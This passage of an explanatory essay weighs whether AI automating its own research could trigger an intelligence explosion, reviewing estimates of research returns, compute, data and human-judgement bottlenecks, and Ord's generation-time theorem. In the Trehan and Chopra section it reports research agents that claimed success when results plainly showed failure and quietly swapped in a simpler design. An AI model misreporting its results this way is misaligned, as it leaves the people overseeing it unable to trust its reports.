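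Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold in about 1.5 years, compared with 4.1 years in the explosive case above. Their *r* is slightly lower, at about 1.4, so it doesn't explain the difference. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the gap between the two exponents is 0.39 instead of 0.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by 31% instead of 15%. They also assume that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, which is slightly more than a sixfold increase a year instead of threefold. The wider gap nearly halves the wait, and the faster start cuts the remaining time by 40%. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the starting pace and λ minus β determine how quickly it does.

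A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that twice as many researchers working at the same time would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to divide up the most valuable work. With the same *r* and starting pace but a λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace would take almost three years.

The slower version also needs far more room for improvement. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency rises about 370-fold before the pace reaches ten times its starting value. Researchers have already made a larger gain on GPT-2-level training since 2019. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, efficiency has to rise 100,000-fold, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

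### Estimates of the returns to research

The usually quoted range for *r*, 1.2 to 1.9, comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year, and took their measure of progress from earlier estimates of how fast efficiency had grown.

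The central estimates are all above 1, and the one for language models is the highest, but all are very uncertain. Only the 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort with data from OpenAI. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute is weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, as they suggest, *r* is about 0.96.

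Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives an *r* of 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. The result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If effort still triples, *r* is about 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold and about 2.1 when it grows tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Both estimate that software progress would not accelerate if research labour stayed fixed. That would mean β is above 0 for software too, but it does not settle whether *r* is above 1.

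The same applies to a 2026 post by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which the economist Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an explosion less likely.

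That new ideas get harder to find is a weak reason to doubt acceleration. Even with an *r* of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. To rule out acceleration, the research needed for each doubling would have to grow faster than AI increases the amount of research that can be done.

Estimates of *r* all have serious weaknesses. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which were largely inspired by work in computer vision. Data from one company miss the academic research that the company builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it would raise the estimates.

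Other errors push in the opposite direction. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some methods help only at large scale, so part of the apparent software progress may really be due to compute. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias *r* upwards. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all of their estimates would fall by a factor of three, to below 1, if compute for experiments stayed fixed while AI added researchers. However, most estimates leave out gains from post-training, and including them would raise *r*.

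The most awkward weakness is that the estimates of *r* use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, or how much computing power each one needs. A more efficient training method lets a company build a more capable system, but it doesn't directly give the company more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". That number could be too high, or it could be too low, since a single genius may do what any number of mediocre researchers cannot.

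Ramez Naam reads the available data much more pessimistically. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he expects diminishing returns to persist even if AI does all the research. He says he could easily be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Together, these results leave *r* close enough to 1 that it could be above or below it. The evidence doesn't justify confidence that diminishing returns will stop an explosion, or that they won't.

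### Adding a million researchers at once

The worked cases and Chan and colleagues' 1.5-year figure start from today's pace of progress, so they leave out an initial jump. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, a company can immediately run a huge AI workforce on its existing chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute alone could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for errors, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate starts from OpenAI having enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. It counts 500,000 tokens as a day's work for one researcher, because AI systems used about that many in a test of AI research skills, on tasks they had up to eight hours to complete.

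Suppose the workforce grows a thousandfold overnight. With a λ of 0.6, the pace of progress rises 63-fold. Even if *r* is only 0.75, the pace takes more than four months to fall back to ten times its old value, and in that time efficiency rises 10,000-fold. At the old pace of tripling each year, the same gain would have taken over eight years. An *r* below 1 would therefore rule out progress that keeps speeding up, but not years of progress squeezed into months. This fits badly with the claim of Chan and colleagues that an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, unless the period in which AI takes over the research counts as part of it.

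The size of the jump depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.2, a thousandfold larger workforce speeds up progress only fourfold. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that extra AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) help much less than most models of an intelligence explosion assume. He finds that more agents get through many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. His result probably understates λ for a whole company, because a company has many separate problems for its agents to work on.

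A λ that fits ordinary research probably wouldn't hold if the number of researchers jumped a thousandfold. Economists developed the Jones model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on GPT models, would still have to wait for experiments to finish. My 63-fold figure therefore illustrates how much λ matters, and a real company would probably get far less.

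### Picking the low apples

The Jones model also assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one. AI agents already improve algorithms without help, yet companies still employ human researchers. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026).

They picture the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower ones. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

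*h* × e^(−*H*−*G*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*H*)

where *H* is spending on people multiplied by how fast they find apples, and *G* is the same for agents. (Cunningham and Shetty write *h* as λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in Jones's model.) Agents shrink only the first term. However much money a company spends on them, the high apples in the second term stay on the tree until people pick them.

Suppose that agents can reach only 60% of the apples but find them five times as fast as people for the same money. On a small budget, people pick 18% of the apples and agents pick 38%. With 4.5 times that budget, each pick 59%. With nine times the small budget, people pick 83% and agents pick 60%, the most they can reach.

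In the Jones model, a larger AI workforce speeds up progress for as long as it keeps working. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents pushes the frontier forward once, then runs out of ideas it can reach. After that, progress depends on people, who advance at the same proportional rate as before. An agent might do as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice does not produce two weeks of work. Cunningham and Shetty judged that in March 2026 agents could improve well-studied algorithms by the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work before they got stuck.

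Their evidence is mostly that the agents' discoveries were shallow. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and he said the work was not yet ground-breaking research.

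A public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible shows a similar gap. A person invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's weights, which cut the training time by 21%, and other developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two improvements from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

These examples are already dated. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of a well-known list of open problems, mostly the easiest, and that about six hundred remained. Later in 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, expects AI to make similar progress in AI research. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining ideas from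 neighbouring fields, and that AI systems can check their answers and practise thousands of times.

The comparison to picking apples fits some parts of AI research better than others. An agent can test a new prompt or a faster piece of code in minutes. But testing whether a change to pretraining works at full scale is slow and expensive, and Cunningham and Shetty guess that most of the remaining improvements to pretraining are hard to find.

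The model also simplifies research in ways that favour the critics. Its tree never grows, whereas a human discovery such as Muon usually creates new small improvements for agents to find. The agents' reach rises with each generation of AI models, so if companies release new ones often enough, a series of one-time jumps looks like steady progress.

For the jumps to turn into explosive growth, each doubling of the agents' time horizon would have to enable more than one doubling in the next generation. That would require many ideas just beyond the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty have no estimate of how many there are, and they call their own model of the full feedback loop a proof of concept.

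## Could a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement hold the loop back?

Most estimates of the returns to research treat research effort as a single quantity, as if enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of anything else. But an AI company also needs chips for experiments, data for training, and people for the decisions that AI systems still make badly. If its AI workforce grows a thousandfold and one of these hardly grows, it becomes a bottleneck, and even a high *r* may not help.

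### When part of the work cannot speed up

Suppose AI can speed up 95% of a research project but not the other 5%. By the same arithmetic as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, a project that used to take 100 days would still take at least 5, so it could go at most 20 times faster.

This calculation treats the two kinds of work as perfect complements, like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. With substitutes, such as butter and margarine, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Most inputs lie somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. It is 0 for perfect complements, between 0 and 1 for inputs that mostly need each other, and above 1 for inputs that can largely replace each other.

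The table shows how much effective research effort grows when a company gets far more researchers but no extra compute. It assumes that researchers and compute matter equally at the start.

| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | no limit |

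Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, sets out the economists' case in the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a σ of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. But at thirty times the pace, a year of progress takes 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition for as long as it lasts. With a σ of 0.5, the pace would only double, and there would be no explosion by any definition. To rule out an explosion, critics therefore have to show that compute and researchers are strong complements, not just weak ones.

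### Can better thinking replace experiments?

There are plausible arguments both for and against a shortage of computing power holding the loop back. More researchers could design better experiments and choose them more carefully, so they would need less computing power. But someone eventually has to test the ideas, and the tests can take a huge amount of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company-year they estimated wages, the price of compute, the number of staff and the amount of compute used for research.

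Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Each 1% fall in the relative price went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) of 2.58. If that is right, a shortage of compute would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became *more* expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if the experiments were essential. This version gives a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which compute and researchers' labour are perfect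 complements.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, algorithmic efficiency can grow explosively (their stricter meaning of "intelligence explosion") only if ideas become *easier* to find as algorithms improve. But then human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They repeated both calculations on different samples:

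| Data | σ if researchers need compute | σ if they need near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. If the inputs matter equally at the start, a value of 0.89 would cap the gain from extra researchers at about 325-fold. That cap is high enough to make little practical difference, but the shift to below 1 shows how sensitive even the better-supported estimate is to guesses about prices.

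The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year went into final training runs. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, which they admit could make the estimate "badly wrong". A σ near 0 may come from the assumption rather than from how research works.

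A theoretical reply is that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments that reach a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, so progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, even if neither input can easily replace the other. This reply fails if useful experiments have to keep up with the best models. When a company trains its best model on a fixed number of chips, better algorithms don't let it run more full-size tests.

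A lot depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting from small runs, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips would keep rising.

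### Methods that pay off at large scale

Past progress gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the important inventions of those years, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the inventions cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, still gave a factor of less than 100.

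Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The bigger one is the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy accuracy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The other change is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which gives a 3.7-fold gain. Improvements that help equally at any scale give a further 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these can explain a gain of about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the two scale-dependent changes.

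This could mean that much past progress in algorithms was a by-product of growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. As training runs grow, the advantage of a recent type of Transformer over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in algorithms and prevent researchers from noticing good methods, because some look unimpressive in small tests.

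The effect on *r* could be large. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, and a 100-fold gain is about 6.6. If only the smaller gain were available without more compute, Ho and Whitfill's central *r* for language models would fall from about 1.9 to about 0.9.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a fixed supply of compute can still be large. If a company had a 2023-sized training budget that never grew, and its researchers then invented the Transformer, they would get the full 352-fold gain at once. A company that stopped buying chips today would lose only the extra gains from further growth in compute.

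Cunningham and colleagues add that methods may have favoured large scale because compute was growing. Researchers who expect four times as much compute next year have little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, they would look for different methods, and nobody knows what they would find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes the most important question, whether algorithms could drive an explosion with total compute held constant, from the narrower questions that researchers can study.

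The largest model in the experiments had only about 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The two changes still account for most of the explained gain when Gundlach and colleagues raise or lower the measured difference in scaling by a quarter. But few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large training runs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and anything invented after 2023.

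### Does progress come from better data?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include every gain that extra compute doesn't explain, so better training data counts as better algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large fraction of the gains. The language model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to bigger datasets that match the tested skills much more closely. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial maths, coding and multiple-choice questions.

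Millidge presented no measurements and called the evidence "just vibes", but suggested testing old and new designs by training them on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped old designs about as much as new ones.

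These were small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen data because they have little room for anything else. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of much larger training runs in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models matters less. Much of it makes large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, and a measure of compute savings doesn't count this.

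If data drive much of AI progress, an explosion depends on how quickly AI systems can improve the data. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert-written material makes a sudden leap to superintelligence less likely. Patel and Han say that the supply of web text is nearly fixed and that filtering it better has limited benefits. But they also report a good reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Many past improvements in pretraining data came from testing different data, which automated researchers could do much faster. So even if data explain most past progress, we still don't know whether AI could speed progress up.

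### Data that AI systems make for themselves

AI systems already produce much of their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers. A model can write and attempt thousands of maths problems, and developers then train the next model on only the solutions that pass the check. Coding works similarly, because a computer can test whether a program works. This would help an intelligence explosion, since AI research consists largely of code and AI developers already employ experts in the field.

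Messier fields are harder for models to learn because nobody can automatically check whether a legal strategy or a business plan was good, and the outcome may take years to appear. Current models also don't understand such work well enough to invent realistic examples to train on. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. He also estimates that a person hears and reads the equivalent of about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

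Optimists draw the opposite lesson from this gap. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Davidson argues that people prove much more efficient learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If automated researchers found a comparably efficient learning method, they could develop it mostly in digital environments and would need only a little human data to confirm that it worked outside them.

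Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, disputes the first step, in which AI masters AI research. That work includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks that it would take months to collect enough material and that the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such delays to add several years.

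People who make training data see the same shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. To teach models to resist attacks in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, the company needs experts at carrying out such attacks, and the supply of them is limited. McIntyre says anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed's argument depends on AI needing examples from people, but it could need far fewer if Davidson is right about efficient learning. Neither has shown how long it would take to find such a method. They therefore disagree about how long a data shortage would delay progress. A shortage would probably mean that coding and AI research improve first and other work later.

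### What AI researchers still do badly

Human judgement could be the hardest bottleneck to measure. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to outline, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code and the papers. Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on the limits of a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to a conference that required AI first authors.

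The failures were often basic. In one project, the coding agent hit a time limit after 1% of the training steps and replaced the planned design with a simpler, more familiar one. In another, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline system performed 95% below its published level. They also claimed success when the results plainly showed failure. People still chose which ideas to pursue, ended most of the failed experiments and toned down the claims in the finished paper.

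Four projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and the models date from 2025. Trehan and Chopra cite a time horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes for a leading model of November 2025. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, their average pace since 2023, they would reach about 20 hours by December 2026. Many execution failures, such as losing track of earlier decisions, should become rarer as models handle longer tasks.

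Weak research taste, meaning poor judgement of which ideas and results are worth pursuing, may last longer. *Agon* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that abandons an idea after one negative result, although experienced researchers know that a bug is often to blame. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a benchmark that compares agents' proposals with the research that people later published. The agents knew much of the relevant literature and picked similar directions, but seldom proposed the specific approaches that people chose. Newer models and more context did not change this.

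This kind of test could penalise good ideas that people hadn't thought of, but the proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker. Models may also lack taste partly because they have little data to learn it from. Trehan and Chopra note that published papers rarely record failed attempts or explain why an obvious approach doesn't work. AI companies have records of their own failed experiments and could train models on them.

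### Capability and efficiency

Whether such weaknesses stop an explosion depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do the tasks that only people can do now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The paper shows that, with compute and staff fixed, progress keeps speeding up only if both improve fast enough. Tadepalli calls this continued acceleration an explosion, and in his model it is also singular growth.

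Progress in AI's efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in its capability, or the other way round. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, each of which has to be above 1. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses the time horizon and the lengths of the tasks on which METR measures it. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people have to do half of the work now, their share falls to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three. After allowing for the part of this progress that came from extra compute, he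 gets a return on capability of 3.45.

Both estimated returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of runs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

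Human bottlenecks are also much less severe in the model than in the calculation with a 20-fold limit, which assumes that tasks are perfect complements. Tadepalli's central value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61, so a company can partly make up for scarce human work by doing much more of everything else. If people still had to do 5% of the work, research could reach at most about 2,000 times the level that people could reach alone.

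Both returns look somewhat too high. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate accounts for growth in research staff but not in research compute. If compute made up two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, the return would fall to about 0.8. The model also deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it cannot be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Research taste doesn't fit this assumption, because an experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which of twenty experiments to run, while a model that can write code for days may still choose badly. If people keep making these short decisions, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than this assumption implies.

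### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The case for each of these compute bottlenecks depends on a company's chips staying fixed, which leaves out the slower loops through revenue and chip design. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such loops. Discoveries in one research field help other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

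In their simulation, based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to singular growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This condition is similar to the one Tadepalli sets on capability.

Software research would not have to meet the test on its own, which considerably weakens the argument from scarce compute. More chips would also restore the gains that appear only in larger training runs. But this reasoning starts from fully automated software research, which is a lot to assume given the evidence on research taste. Extra chips would also not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments if companies used them all to train bigger models.

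### How to settle the compute question

Ho and Whitfill proposed the most useful experiment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials too. To measure σ directly, a company would also have to vary the amount of AI labour. It could give some teams ten times as many AI agents, some ten times as much compute, some both, and some neither. Compute would be a severe bottleneck if the teams with only more agents did no better than those with neither, and a minor one if they did nearly as well as those with both.

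The company would then have to test the improvements in nearly full-size training runs, because a method that works in a small run may not work in a large one, and vice versa. Very few companies could afford such runs.

Publishing existing records would be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the share of research spending that goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. Yearly figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Companies could also report how large a training run had to be before each important improvement showed a clear benefit.

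OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The error figures alone cannot show how much of this acceleration came from larger training runs rather than better data or algorithms. Working that out would also require OpenAI to publish the compute behind each model and the result of training a model with an old recipe and the new amount of compute.

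## How fast can progress get if every round takes time?

An AI company with all the chips, data and good judgement it needed would still have to wait for each improved system before that system could help build the next. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the generation time, a term he borrows from epidemiology, where it means the time between one infection and the infections it causes. The Jones model leaves generation time out. Like most equations for an intelligence explosion, it treats feedback as continuous, so every small improvement speeds up research immediately.

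That is a good approximation when rounds are short. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the howl rises in small steps that listeners often don't notice. Rounds in AI research can be much longer. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but finding a better way to pretrain the next model takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades.

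### Three kinds of growth

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Writers on both sides often assume that it can't, partly because in the equation economists usually use, all growth faster than exponential does.

Suppose capability *A* grows at a speed *f*(*A*) that depends only on its current level. The time it takes to reach infinity is ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), the sum of the times for all the small steps on the way, and growth is singular if that time is finite. If the speed is proportional to *A*, the time is infinite and growth is exponential. If the speed is proportional to *A*², the time is finite. A speed proportional to *A* × log *A* falls between these cases. Growth then eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. The table shows the total gain in each case, with the same starting level and speed.

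| Years | Exponential (*A*) | Faster than exponential (*A* × log *A*) | Singular (*A*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 5.6-fold | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 600-fold | – |
| 3 | 20-fold | 190 million-fold | – |

The middle case could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes a little more as the total grows, because they learn from each other. Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the singularity, thought this form more plausible than the singular ones. Ord quotes him doubting that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

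The middle case is rare in continuous equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) imagined computers doing all the research and kept weakening the link between knowledge and computing power to see when growth would stop reaching infinity in finite time. Growth still reached infinity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in proportion. He had expected growth to stay finite in the region in between. But these equations reach infinity so easily partly because they let improvements compound at every instant.

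### What happens when rounds take time

Ord therefore counts rounds. Let *T*ₙ be the time the *n*th round takes and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. The theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

Σ *T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite

Capability can pass every level before a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish before that date and their gains add up to more than any limit. If only finitely many rounds finish, capability on that date is a sum of finitely many finite gains, so it is finite. If infinitely many rounds finish but their gains have a finite total, capability stays below that total. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level before the date.

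A minimum generation time rules out singular growth. If no round can take less than a month, at most 120 rounds fit into ten years. Even if each round multiplies capability by a million, capability after ten years is still finite, and the same is true for any other date.

Huge gains per round also can't make growth singular if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the other, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/*n*. Only the second process is singular. But if both start at a level of 1, the second reaches only about 11 in ten years and takes about a century to reach infinity, while the first reaches a number with 620 digits in little more than two years. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous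 the next few years would be.

The theorem also means that a shrinking doubling time on a chart of AI progress is not enough to show that growth is singular. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, and it could keep falling towards zero, but the growth would not be singular, because the rounds aren't getting shorter. Likewise, if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year and 81 million-fold in two years, but there would be no date at which it became infinite.

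### Solomonoff's doublings

The best-known example of rounds that keep shortening comes from AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that this pace is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. Cheaper computers then let the same budget pay for more artificial scientists, which shortens the doubling time further.

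How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on spending. If one year's budget, at the starting price, buys enough machines to match the whole human field, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold. Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have broken down, and he guessed instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He compared the effect to meeting relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year.

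In Ord's simpler version, computers design faster computers, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 24 months, the next take 12, 6, 3 and so on, and the total never exceeds 48 months. But if no doubling can take less than 3 months, the first four take 45 months (24 + 12 + 6 + 3) and each later one takes 3 months.

| Months | Every doubling takes 24 months | Doublings keep getting shorter | Doublings shorten to 3 months |
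|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 42 | 3.4-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 45 | 3.7-fold | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 48 | 4-fold | infinite | 32-fold |
| 60 | 5.7-fold | – | 512-fold |

The last two columns match until month 45. A critic would be right that the infinite column is impossible, but computers would still be 512 times as fast after five years, compared with 5.7 times at the old pace.

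### How long rounds take now

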